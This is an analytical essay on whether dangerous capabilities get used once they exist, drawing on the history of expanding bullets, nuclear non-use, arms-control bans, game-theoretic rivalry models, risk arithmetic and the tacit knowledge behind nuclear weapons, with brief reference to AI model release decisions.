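# Whether dangerous capabilities get used once they exist, and how refusal and public pressure restrain them

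## What counts as using, restraining and normalising a capability

Technological restraint means deciding not to build, field, release or use a technology when one could. Governments, companies and individual scientists have all exercised it over weapons, sometimes under public pressure. Historians and political scientists disagree about how much such decisions matter. Some hold that a military capability, once it exists, will eventually be used, because rivals compete and no commander wants to fight without the best tool available. Others point to weapons that states banned, abandoned or left in storage. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence, whose developers must decide whether to build and release models that could, for example, carry out a cyberattack.

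There is plenty of evidence for both restraint and unrestrained competition. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), lists technologies that governments gave up, including radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, begin by observing that states usually compete in military technology without any formal or informal agreement restraining them.

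People who debate this tend to conflate whether an existing capability gets used with whether pressure, from reluctant engineers or public protest, changes what gets built. Evidence about one question is weak evidence about the other, because the answers can differ. A state might stockpile a weapon despite loud protests and then never use it. A campaign might also stop a project that no general would have wanted to use.

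### Where restraint can act

A capability is the practical ability to produce an effect. A working weapon provides one, as does an AI model that can break into a computer network, but a sketch of a weapon does not. Fielding a weapon means giving it to forces that could use it. Using it means employing it against an opponent, so owning it, testing it or threatening someone with it does not count as use.

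Restraint can apply at any stage from research to use, and Scharre and Lamberth sort agreements by whether they restrict a weapon's research, development, production, fielding or employment. Non-proliferation treaties try to prevent access to the underlying technology. Bans such as the one on land mines leave the technology available but forbid states to make or stockpile the weapon. Other treaties limit the number of weapons or regulate how soldiers may use them. Enemies can also restrain themselves through a tacit understanding, without a treaty. An actor can hold back alone, which is the sort of case that interests Maas. His definition in the Verfassungsblog essay also requires a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely. A company that withholds a model for six months is restraining itself, but it would not meet that definition.

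Expanding bullets, commonly known as dum-dums, went through every stage and were effectively restrained only at the last. Their hard metal jacket leaves the tip uncovered, so they flatten on impact and tear a wide wound. Hunters were using them by the 1870s. *Against the laws of humanity* (Chas, 2026) links the military version to a British complaint that the army's new small-bore rifle did not stop a charging man, because its fully jacketed bullet could pass straight through him. Ordnance factories at Woolwich and elsewhere in the empire made several versions of an expanding .303 round, and British troops fired expanding bullets on India's north-western frontier and in Sudan in 1898. An 1868 declaration had outlawed small explosive projectiles, but it did not cover expanding bullets, which contain no explosive.

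Opposition to expanding bullets came after they were already in use. Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth, in *Humanitarian bullets and man-killers*, attribute the 1899 ban on them largely to a media spectacle about the wounds. A German professor, Paul von Bruns, had fired expanding bullets into animal carcasses and published what he saw. British critics replied that he had used soft-nosed German Mauser bullets, not dum-dums. The Swiss and Dutch delegations raised the matter at that year's Hague peace conference, which adopted the ban despite British and American votes against it.

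Parties to the *Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets* agree only "to abstain from the use" of these bullets, so they may still design, make and store them. The ban applies only in a war between parties, and it lapses as soon as a non-party joins one of the sides.

Even so, armies have mostly kept to it. Britain had not yet joined when it fought the Boers in South Africa from 1899 to 1902, but Chas notes that the *Daily Mail* praised the government for going back to the older bullet. He adds that by the time Britain acceded in August 1907, it had dropped all plans to use expanding bullets in combat. The United States never joined, and the Dutch government's treaty database does not list it as a party to the *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of bullets*. In the First World War both sides accused each other of firing illegal bullets. Cornish (2015), in *Expanding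 Bullets*, explains that ammunition design had changed so much by 1914 that deciding which bullets were illegal had become very subjective. Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, knew of no proven violation in over a century. They also thought the wording had aged, because a bullet can comply with the technical description and still cause the very large wounds that the drafters apparently wanted to prevent.

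No one has proved that expanding bullets were used after 1899 in a war between parties to the Declaration, but police officers commonly shoot people with them. *Expanding Bullets*, part of a study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the reasons: the bullet is less likely to go through a suspect and hit someone else, and more likely to stop the suspect from firing back. Police normally fire it from a pistol, with much less energy than a rifle. According to *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* (2016), the only other weapons that police may use but soldiers may not use in combat are riot control agents such as tear gas.

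### Norms, taboos and what becomes ordinary

A norm is a shared standard of acceptable conduct, whether or not it is written into law. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, stress the element of "ought", meaning that people approve of those who keep a norm and disapprove of those who break it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* defines norms only as shared expectations about behaviour. Finnemore and Sikkink's account is more useful for explaining restraint because it distinguishes disapproval from mere expectation. For example, everyone may expect an army not to bring a gun that jams, but nobody would think it immoral to bring one.

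Researchers cannot observe a norm directly, so they look for the excuses states make for going against it. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the United States explaining why it had to keep land mines in South Korea, an explanation it would not have needed to give if nobody objected to mines. Britain made similar excuses at The Hague. Its delegate, Sir John Ardagh, said that he wholly approved of the principles behind the rule he was voting against, but he denied that the dum-dum bullet was needlessly cruel and argued that his soldiers needed it against "savage races". His excuses are decent evidence that a norm existed, but not that it restrained anyone, since he was defending the weapon. Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately separate evidence of a norm from evidence of restraint, because a researcher who infers the norm from the restraint cannot then use the norm to explain the restraint.

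A taboo is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as wrong whatever the gain. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* quotes a scholarly definition, "a particularly forceful kind of normative prohibition". A prohibition that gives way for a large enough gain, or against a sufficiently despised enemy, is a norm but not yet a taboo. The rule against dum-dums began as this weaker kind. The surgeon Friedrich von Esmarch, who appealed to the conference to ban them, conceded that they were perhaps excusable against "fanatical barbarians". The ICRC reports that American military lawyers have since held that expanding ammunition is lawful given "a clear showing of military necessity".

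Normalisation is the process by which people come to treat as ordinary a practice that they once saw as exceptional or wrong. The usual sign is that people stop making excuses for it. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) suspect that many Americans would feel little about a breach of the expanding-bullet ban, because big-box retailers sell the ammunition. Their experiment did not test this. A lack of objections is also hard to interpret, because people don't object to practices they have never heard of. To show normalisation, a researcher needs a record of earlier objections and some sign that the same sort of people have since stopped making them.

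### Why a weapon might stay unused

An army may leave a weapon unused because it does not work, because it offers no advantage over what the army already has, because the army fears retaliation, or because somebody thinks using it would be wrong. For nuclear weapons, Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo*, adds an element of sheer luck and considers the usual explanation, deterrence, "either wrong or incomplete".

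These explanations should leave different evidence. A weapon that did not work will have poor test results, and its owner will probably have stopped funding it. Historians can use the planners' own comparisons to judge whether a weapon offered an advantage, and the most informative case is one where the planners rated it best for the job but their superiors still declined to use it. Fear of retaliation should vary with the enemy, because an army that holds back for that reason alone will use the weapon against people who cannot retaliate in kind. Moral objection is the hardest to establish. The best evidence would be someone objecting in private when using the weapon would have helped and the enemy could not have retaliated.

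The explanations are hard to separate in the case of expanding bullets. Outright failure does not explain why Britain gave them up, since its War Office thought them indispensable in colonial fighting (although, as Chas notes, the current American law-of-war manual attributes their general disuse to technical problems such as possible malfunctions). Lack of advantage is a much better explanation. Few armies apart from Britain's used the bullets in combat, so most governments that voted for the ban gave up very little. The surgeon Sir Alexander Ogston complained at the time that ordinary high-velocity bullets also made terrible wounds, and if he was right, an army that switched to them did not lose much killing power. Fear of the enemy's ammunition also played a part. In 1907 Britain's military delegates advised signing only if everyone did, because they feared meeting an opponent whose bullets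 stopped men better than their own. Scharre and Lamberth think that restraint in the heat of war generally comes from fear of reprisal, not from international condemnation.

The choice of targets cannot establish whether fear of retaliation or moral belief restrained British use of expanding bullets. British troops fired them at Afghans and Sudanese, who could not respond in kind, but seem to have gone back to jacketed bullets against the Boers, who had modern rifles. Fear of retaliation would produce that pattern, but so would the morality of the day, because Esmarch and many others thought such wounds intolerable among Europeans and excusable elsewhere. Letters and minutes might settle the question.

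Armies generally don't use expanding bullets in civil wars, and the ICRC argues that this is "not purely coincidental", since states agree that the bullets cause unnecessary suffering. That may well be true, but the ICRC also notes that armies carry the same ammunition into civil wars as into international ones. That alone would account for much of the abstention, because soldiers whose army stocks only jacketed rounds have nothing else to fire.

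Explanations can also combine. A minister with no moral objection to a weapon may refuse it because voters would be outraged, so the refusal still depends on moral belief, but the voters' rather than the minister's. Such cases are important for judging whether public pressure matters, and they are easy to mistake for pure calculation. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay describes a related error, in which a state drops a promising technology because of its risks, its cost or moral scruples, and later observers assume the technology could never have worked because otherwise the state would have raced to build it.

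### The trouble with "eventually"

The technological imperative is the claim that technical possibility itself pushes institutions to build and use things. Its popular form, "someone will use it eventually", can't be refuted as it stands because it has no time limit. Someone who holds it can answer "not yet" to the 81 years without a nuclear attack.

A little arithmetic shows how empty the claim is. Suppose that the chance of use in any one year is *p*, the same every year and independent of what went before. The chance of at least one use in *n* years is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which climbs towards certainty for any *p* above zero. If *p* is 1%, use becomes more likely than not after 69 years. If *p* is 0.1%, that takes 693 years. "Eventually" is true in both worlds, and for anyone alive today they are very different worlds. Nor does a clean record do much to distinguish them: even a yearly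 chance of about 3.6% would produce 81 quiet years one time in twenty. (Real years are not independent, because crises cluster, so the record is probably less informative still.)

Believers can also protect the claim that capabilities get used once they exist by adjusting what counts as a real capability. *Technology for nonviolent struggle* (Martin, 2001) lists technologies that were developed but never became dominant, including supersonic airliners, microfiche publishing and passive solar housing. The explanation that better technologies win is circular if a technology is judged better because it won. Believers can use the same reasoning to dismiss any unused weapon as never truly useful.

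A testable version of the claim that dangerous capabilities get used once they exist needs a time limit and a definition of use. One version might be that an army that fields a new weapon will fire it at an enemy within twenty years, provided it fights a war in that time. If the army stays at peace, not firing the weapon isn't evidence of restraint. The test also needs a fair list of cases. According to the Verfassungsblog essay, people remember dangerous new weapons well but remember little or nothing about weapons that nobody built. This bias distorts the count of weapons that pressure prevented more than the count of what armies did with the weapons they had.

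Deterrent threats are hard to classify under any definition of use. A state that keeps missiles ready, and makes sure its rival knows, gets much of their benefit without launching one. If use means employing a weapon against an opponent, this is a threat rather than use. The distinction is worth keeping because launching a missile kills people, but "non-use" is still an odd description of a weapon that crews keep on alert every day. Threats also make leaders' motives harder to judge. A leader who would never order a launch has good reason to sound willing, since admitting the truth would weaken the threat, so public statements are a poor guide to whether a taboo restrains that leader.

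### What each kind of evidence can show

Comparative history can reveal patterns across many weapons. Scharre and Lamberth, for instance, conclude that arms control has the best chance when a weapon's military value is low relative to its perceived horribleness, the rule is simple and few countries have to agree. They count an agreement as a success if it restrains states' behaviour, which is sensible but does not show why states held back. Archives can reveal the motives behind individual decisions if officials recorded their reasoning and the papers were later released. Observers of current practice can describe what armies now do with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. These observers have to work around military secrecy, and they cannot yet know which habits will last.

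Case histories of scientists who refused weapons work, or of public campaigns, establish who did what and in which order, but not what would have happened if the scientist had stayed or nobody had marched. For refusals, the unknown is replaceability, the degree to which someone else does the work that the refuser declines.

Survey experiments allow a comparison because researchers randomly give respondents different versions of a scenario. In January 2023, Allison and colleagues asked 1,046 American adults about hypothetical military strikes, varying the expected civilian casualties, the effectiveness and the type of weapon. If support differs between a chemical and a conventional strike with the same casualties and effectiveness, the difference must come from the weapon, or from what people associate with it. But the respondents were not in combat, and few of them will ever choose a weapon.

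AI companies' records are recent and often give exact dates, so researchers can measure how long a developer withheld a capability. But companies write their announcements with customers and regulators in mind, and researchers cannot count a model that a developer built, shelved and never mentioned.

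## Theory: why an available capability might or might not be used

People who predict that someone will use a capability once it exists can have different reasons. Some think technical possibility itself encourages use. Others point to the institutions that paid for the weapon, fear of a rival, or the ease of using it. Others argue statistically that, whatever the cause, use becomes likely given enough actors or enough years. Several of these arguments are much better at explaining why states build weapons than why they fire them.

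### From "can" to "ought"

Philosophers since Kant have held that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. In the late 1960s the planning theorist Hasan Ozbekhan reversed the phrase. His essay *The Triumph of Technology*, subtitled "'Can' Implies 'Ought'", describes a civilisation that regards technology as triumphant and treats feasibility as a reason to act. Ozbekhan objected to this. He wanted planners to settle their norms before assessing what was feasible, which he thought would free policy from expediency.

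American defence planning is a fair example of feasibility coming before need. Pretorius (2008), in *The Technological Culture of War*, describes how the Pentagon switched from planning around particular threats to planning around capabilities. New equipment takes 10 to 30 years to develop and buy, and planners doubted that they could predict the enemy that far ahead. They tried instead to have an answer to every technology an enemy might conceivably use. Under that approach, the fact that somebody could build a weapon is already an argument for a programme, even if the weapon doesn't suit any known conflict.

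The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the broader claim that modern technology has efficiency and rational control built into it, and that efficiency gradually displaces every other standard. On this view, an officer who prefers the less effective of two weapons has no argument that the institution recognises. Pretorius groups Ellul's claim with other "dystopian" views of technology. She objects that it covers only the people who design and direct weapons, when soldiers, civilians under attack and protesters also influence what a technology comes to mean and sometimes what it becomes. Ellul's claim also does not easily explain why the British army gave up expanding bullets, which it thought more effective.

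Barry Buzan, a scholar of international relations, made the technological imperative part of a theory of arms competition. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Dynamics* (2024), a book on American and Chinese rivalry from the Turkish think tank SETA, uses three of Buzan's models. In the action-reaction model, states arm because their rivals do. In the domestic structure model, they arm because of interests at home. In the technological imperative model, weapons improve because technology in general improves, so states would keep modernising even if no rival were arming and no domestic group were pushing for weapons.

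Reppy (1990), in *The Technological Imperative in Strategic Thought*, summarises where Buzan thought this led. Governments cannot stop civilian technology from reaching the military, so new weapons keep upsetting whatever balance states have reached. There is then no way out of the security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the others less safe. Reppy disagreed, arguing that new technology results from social and political choices and that politics can therefore control it. (Buzan later rewrote the book with Eric Herring, and they tried to get away from its determinism.)

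Pretorius explains that such choices are easy to miss afterwards because people forget that various groups bargained over a design, and see the one they settled on as the only technically sensible outcome. Martin more bluntly calls determinism a convenient excuse for ignoring human choices and the exercise of power. Many ideas were also never carried through. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* describes how the physicist Edward Teller wanted to melt Arctic ice with hydrogen bombs, and how Freeman Dyson spent years on a rocket propelled by nuclear explosions. People still know about both schemes but don't pursue them.

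Reppy's objection shows that somebody chooses, but not that choosing differently is easy. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, takes an intermediate position that he calls "a voluntary determinism". Societies expect a new technology to do more than its designers intended, and they mostly welcome this, so they make no plans to prevent the side effects. The people it harms often learn that they had an interest at stake only after the technology has spread, when they can ask for little besides compensation. Opposition to expanding bullets, for example, came after British troops were already firing them. If Winner is right, restraint is possible but usually comes late, and we should expect few pre-emptive bans, which states agree before anyone has used the weapon in battle.

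### Institutions that have already paid

A weapons programme creates jobs, careers and contracts, and the people who hold them have reasons to keep it going. Critics call the alliance of armed forces, arms industry and government the military-industrial complex. Pretorius notes that these critics disagree about whether it is run by military and industrial elites together, by an expanding bureaucracy, or by the corporations. Mary Kaldor, a British analyst, called the result "baroque arsenals", in which weapons grow more sophisticated without a matching gain in security.

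Money already spent adds to the momentum, sometimes for sound reasons. Suppose a government expects a weapon to cost £10 billion and to be worth £6 billion. It shouldn't start. But if optimistic officials start anyway and spend £8 billion, finishing becomes sensible, because the last £2 billion will buy something worth £6 billion. The sunk-cost fallacy is to carry on even when the remaining cost exceeds the benefit, to avoid admitting the waste. In both cases, the government ends up with a weapon that nobody would have ordered at the full price. Majima (2008), in *War and Technology*, suggests a similar argument for keeping nuclear weapons, which is that maintaining them might cost far less than replacing them with something else.

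None of this does much to make use more likely. A contractor earns the same whether the army fires the missile or stores it, and an admiral with one sophisticated, irreplaceable ship may be reluctant to risk it. Momentum also protects existing programmes from new ones. MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* that other parts of the British state, which had their own priorities and did not want to release skilled staff, obstructed Britain's first atomic bomb programme. Institutional momentum probably affects use mainly through war plans. Once officers have trained with a weapon and written it into the plan, holding it back requires a decision by someone senior, whereas using it may not.

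### Rivalry

Fear of a rival is probably the most persuasive reason to expect a capability to spread. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to field a new weapon. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each pair and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B fields the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A fields the weapon** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by fielding the weapon and 3 by holding back. If B fields it, A gets 2 by fielding it too and 1 by holding back. So A does better by fielding the weapon whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both field it and get 2 each, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise without either side being malicious or believing that the weapon is good for the world.

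The conclusion depends on the numbers and on the states meeting only once. Real rivals face each other year after year. Suppose each holds back until the other cheats, and then fields the weapon permanently. A state that cheats gains one point a year until its rival responds and loses one point every year after that. If the response comes after a year, no state gains overall by cheating if it values next year's outcome at least half as much as this year's. A state that discounts each further year by a tenth would lose by cheating if its rival responded within six years. Restraint between rivals therefore depends heavily on how quickly they can catch each other cheating, and it is much harder to maintain for a weapon that one side can hide for a decade than for one that can be counted by satellite.

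The payoffs may also be different, because some weapons are so expensive or dangerous that a state would rather nobody had them, itself included. If the table is changed so that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side and fielding the weapon alone is worth only 3, each state wants to hold back when it thinks the other will. With these numbers, it should hold back whenever it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Restraint then depends on trust. A government that wrongly believes it is in the first situation can start a race that neither side wanted.

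Even where the first table correctly predicts whether states will field a weapon, it can be wrong about whether they will use it. Once both states have nuclear weapons, an attack by either may ruin both. If peace is worth 2 to each and any attack leaves both with 0, neither can gain by attacking. Majima reports the common view that the superpowers left their nuclear weapons unused because the destruction would have been unacceptable. Rivalry can thus push two states to build a weapon that fear of retaliation then discourages them from using. That fear does not protect an opponent who cannot retaliate, and it gives little protection where retaliation would be mild. For example, a state may well jam its enemy's radios even though its own will probably be jammed in return.

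### Weapons that make force cheaper

Martin observes that people can kill in large numbers without technology, but that weapons make it easier "and more tempting". Critics of armed drones make a more specific version of this argument. A government that sends pilots or infantry risks having them killed or captured, and voters notice those losses. A drone's crew sits far from the fighting, so, they say, the government can attack targets it would not previously have risked a soldier's life to attack.

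Drones might also kill fewer bystanders per attack but more in total, because governments could approve more attacks. As an invented example, suppose a government would approve four piloted raids a year, each killing ten bystanders, for a total of forty deaths. If a drone strike kills three bystanders but the government approves twenty strikes a year, sixty die. At these casualty rates, drones increase total bystander deaths if they more than roughly triple the number of attacks.

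Whether drones save lives depends on what the government would have done without them. They save lives if it would have sent bombers, but lead to more deaths if it would have done nothing. A count of drone strikes cannot settle this, because a government that has already decided to fight will naturally choose the safest weapon for its own side. Majima makes a related point about precision weapons, which spare civilians only if commanders use them against military targets. He concludes that the brutality of a war depends on strategic need, the aims of the mission and the tactical situation, as political and military leaders see them. That seems right about the conduct of a war, but it doesn't quite answer the critics of drones, who are worried about the decision to use force in the first place, which leaders make with the likely losses in mind.

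Cheap weapons also increase the number of people who can fight. Majima cites an estimate of 50 to 70 million AK-47 rifles and their variants, which are simple and tough enough for pre-teen boys to carry in wars from central Africa to the Balkans. As weapons get cheaper, the decision to use them spreads from a few governments to anyone who can buy one.

### Many actors and many years

The more actors have a capability, the more likely it is that at least one will use it, even if none is especially reckless. The formula for the chance of use over many years, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, also applies to *n* actors who decide independently and each use the capability with probability *p*. If ten actors each have a 5% chance of using it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

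Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. In their version, several well-meaning actors could each take a step that would affect everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each judges separately whether it would do good. If the step is harmful, a single actor who overrates it is enough to cause the harm. Ten careful actors who each have a 5% chance of misjudging it will cause the harm about 40% of the time.

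The three philosophers suggest that an actor who alone wants to go ahead should treat the others' reluctance as evidence, and often defer to it. If going ahead required a majority of the ten actors, the chance of a mistake would fall to about three in a million. But if any one actor can veto a step, the most pessimistic of them will block some good steps.

Actors seldom decide independently, because governments read the same intelligence and companies hire from the same universities. If ten actors each have a 5% chance of using a capability, the chance that at least one uses it is about 40% if they decide independently, but only 5% if they always decide alike. In the second case, any use would be by all ten. A shared norm might work like this, holding everyone back for a long time and then failing everywhere at once. Differences between actors, on the other hand, can raise the chance of at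 least one use. If nine of the ten have a 1% chance and the tenth has a 41% chance, the average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one use is about 46% if they decide independently. Nearly all of that risk comes from the tenth actor, so restraining the other nine would do little.

Risk accumulates over many years as it does across many actors. A constant risk of 1% a year gives a 55% chance of at least one use in 80 years. Nobody knows the yearly risk of nuclear use, but the record limits it a little. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating such risks, which starts by treating every yearly risk from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After *n* years containing *s* events, the rule estimates the chance of an event in the next year as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For 81 years without nuclear use in war, that is 1/83, or about 1.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of years without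 use gives an approximate 95% upper bound, here 3.7%. The exact calculation gives 3.6%, the yearly risk at which 81 years without use would happen one time in twenty.

The 1.2% estimate is not very reliable, because different statistical choices give results that vary fourfold. Counting 1945 itself, as a year in which use did occur, raises the estimate to 2/84, or 2.4%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting assumption, lowers it to 0.6%. The long-term forecast also depends on the method. A fixed annual risk of 1.2% gives a 62% chance of use over the next 80 years, but Laplace's own assumptions give 49%, because they allow for the possibility that the true risk is very low and treat each further year without use as evidence of that.

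The most doubtful assumption is that the risk is constant. Suppose the risk of use was 10% in each of five crisis years since 1945 and 0.1% in each of the other 76. The chance of getting through all 81 years without use would have been about 55%, so the record would be unsurprising. But the chance of use over the next 80 years would depend almost entirely on the number of crisis years. It would be about 8% with none and about 67% with ten. The record of non-use can't show which forecast is right, because it is the same in both.

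The risk in any one year also depends on what happened in earlier years. Each year without a nuclear attack may strengthen the habit of not using these weapons, or it may leave fewer people who remember what they do. A single attack could horrify governments into restraint or show them that they can get away with it. So the arithmetic shows that small risks add up, but it is a poor way to forecast. Estimating the risk itself requires knowing why leaders held back.

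### Whether a capability can be lost

All these calculations assume that the capability remains available. Most people take that for granted with nuclear weapons, because nobody can erase the world's knowledge of physics. MacKenzie quotes a group of American scholars as saying that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished."

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the world could, in a limited sense, "uninvent" nuclear weapons. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which people can't fully put into words and mostly learn from one another by practice. Libraries preserve explicit knowledge, but a skill dies out if nobody practises it or passes it on. If making a working bomb takes such skills, and all design and production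 stopped for, say, two generations, engineers would still have the documents but would have to reinvent a good deal of what they need to build one.

Part of their evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, and MacKenzie's book sets it out at length in a chapter written with Spinardi. By early 1943 physicists already had the basic idea of the bomb, and some thought the rest would be easy. Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join because he thought the only real difficulty was producing the plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had barely considered.

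Later programmes also struggled, even when they had a design to copy. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Britain set out to reproduce the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. It took five years, longer than the original had taken. The explosive castings shrank unevenly, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Pakistan reportedly received a tested Chinese design and still needed several years to master it. Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted from Western companies but still had no bomb by 1991, after about fifteen years.

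MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that computer models only approximate a real explosion and that judging their results takes years of working beside experienced colleagues and seeing tests. During a three-year pause in testing that began in 1958, some designers came to trust the calculations too much. A test after the pause showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected certain weapons.

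Designers had a motive for saying this, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, because many of them opposed a ban on testing. But the minority who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge important, and so did computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. The histories of other countries' programmes are weaker evidence. Nearly all of those countries had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium while designing the bomb, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. Iraq also lost a reactor to an Israeli air raid in 1981.

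An American experiment in the 1960s complicates the argument. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists, chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, to produce a credible design using only unclassified material. They succeeded, which is good evidence that outsiders can recover the explicit part of the knowledge. It is much weaker evidence that outsiders can build a bomb, since the three never had to cast an explosive or machine plutonium, where the British and Iraqi teams had much of their trouble.

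MacKenzie and Spinardi give three further reasons for not overstating their case. First, everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, which the wartime physicists did not, and this alone would encourage and help direct a later attempt. Second, some of the necessary skills survive outside weapons laboratories, in nuclear power and conventional explosives work. Third, every well-documented programme aimed at a sophisticated arsenal, so a crude bomb might take far less skill. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that it would, though he later endorsed a more cautious assessment. Tacit knowledge also seems to matter less for the step from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb. Three of the four countries known to have followed the United States took that step faster than it had.

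So the knowledge can fade, which would slow anyone trying to rebuild the bomb but probably not permanently prevent them. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare this effect to friction, and suggest that in an open world with good intelligence agencies, others might detect a rebuilding effort before it succeeded. Detecting it in time depends heavily on controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, which they also recommend. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists other things that a new nuclear state would need, including processing plants, money and institutions able to run a huge construction project. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a nuclear weapons complex, which also includes materials, institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons.

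The argument applies poorly to a capability that exists as a computer file. Someone who copies a trained AI model gets everything in it, including whatever its makers could not have explained, and can run it without repeating their work. Training a new model from scratch may still take a good deal of tacit skill.

The difficulty of relearning also complicates nuclear disarmament. Some advocates hope that disarmed states could still deter each other through their ability to rebuild, an idea known as virtual deterrence. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes an analyst named Ford, who doubts this because relearning weapons design after a long absence can be "terribly hard". A government that took Ford's warning seriously would want to keep its designers in practice after giving up its bombs, and the skills would never die out.

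## Comparative history: weapons bans that held and weapons bans that broke

Governments and churches have tried to restrict weapons for more than two thousand years. Scholars who have compared these attempts broadly agree that states give up a weapon most readily when they don't much need it. They can say less about whether a state will give up a weapon it values, because there are few such cases and nobody has a fair sample of the weapons that states might have built.

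### What scholars have compared

Matthijs Maas has compiled the longest list, with about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology. He says that many need much further analysis and calls his ratings of their strength subjective. The list goes well beyond weapons. According to his Verfassungsblog essay, people wove cloth for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, seemingly because nobody had noticed an easy improvement. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Infighting among officials delayed India's nuclear weapons programme. In other cases, the restraint was deliberate. The United States dropped several schemes for missile defence in space, partly because of treaty commitments, and nobody built the bomb Edward Teller designed, which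 would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima.

Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than rational self-interest would predict. His cases show that restraint happens, but they can't show how often, because he did not count the technologies that went ahead. Some of his explanations are also doubtful. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring, but weak batteries explain it at least as well. He credits treaties with ending the weather modification of the Vietnam era. But in Scharre and Lamberth's chronology, the American government renounced it in 1972, five years before the treaty, so the treaty seems to have confirmed a decision the government had already made.

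Scharre and Lamberth summarize 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They consider 29 at least partly successful. Of the rest, they class six as failures, three as short-lived and three as treaties that collapsed after the Cold War, and they cannot judge three of the ancient ones. Two-thirds is a surprisingly high share, but the list includes only weapons that somebody tried to restrict. Some of the successes also kept weapons out of places, such as the moon and the seabed, where few military leaders wanted to put them.

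Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's value, how horrible it is and how simple the rule is, but they also stress whether states can obey the rule in practice and see whether others are obeying it. They find that a ban's legal status makes little difference, since states have broken binding treaties in wartime and kept to informal understandings. Earlier bans seem to help later ones, as the land mine treaty probably helped the one on cluster munitions.

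*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) reviews thirteen kinds of weapon, from poison and crossbows to nuclear bombs, and proposes six criteria for how readily a weapon can be regulated. In Scharre and Lamberth's summary, states resist rules on a weapon that is effective, that their forces already use widely, or that causes wounds military hospitals can treat. Notoriety makes a weapon easier to ban. Powerful states often try to suppress weapons that would upset the existing order. Novelty has made some weapons easier to regulate and others harder.

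Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, counts a ban as successful only if states enact it and it limits use. The successful bans in her history tended to cover weapons that caused needless suffering or killed indiscriminately, had little proven value, and could be replaced by other weapons armies had. Bans were also helped by clear, narrow text, an earlier treaty on something similar, and the participation of many states, including those that had the weapon. She thinks public opinion can matter but is "far from decisive".

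These criteria are hard to test because scholars derived them from the same history they are supposed to explain. Nobody measured how horrible or useful a weapon seemed before finding out whether the ban on it held. Forecasts are a better test. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his criteria to these weapons and thought it unlikely that states would soon agree to a meaningful treaty. Ten years later no treaty bans them, so the forecast was right, but a sceptic might have made the same forecast without any theory.

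| Weapon or practice | Stage restrained | Main reason | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbows against Christians (1097, 1139) | Use | Probably the threat to knights and nobles | Decades at most |
| Firearms in Japan (from 1607) | Production | Political control, with few enemies to fight | About 250 years |
| Small explosive projectiles (1868) | Use | Needless suffering | Still kept in spirit |
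| Projectiles from balloons (1899) | Use | Inaccuracy, danger to civilians | Five years |
| Sinking merchant ships without warning | Use | Safety of civilian crews | Months in 1914–15, weeks in 1939 |
| Bombing of cities | Use | Danger to civilians, fear of reprisal | About a year between Britain and Germany |
| Large warships (1922) | Production | Cost of an arms race | 14 years |
| Missile defences (1972) | Fielding | Stability between two nuclear powers | 30 years |
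| Fragments that X-rays cannot detect (1980) | Use | Suffering with no military benefit | Still in force |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Use and transfer | Needless suffering | Still in force |
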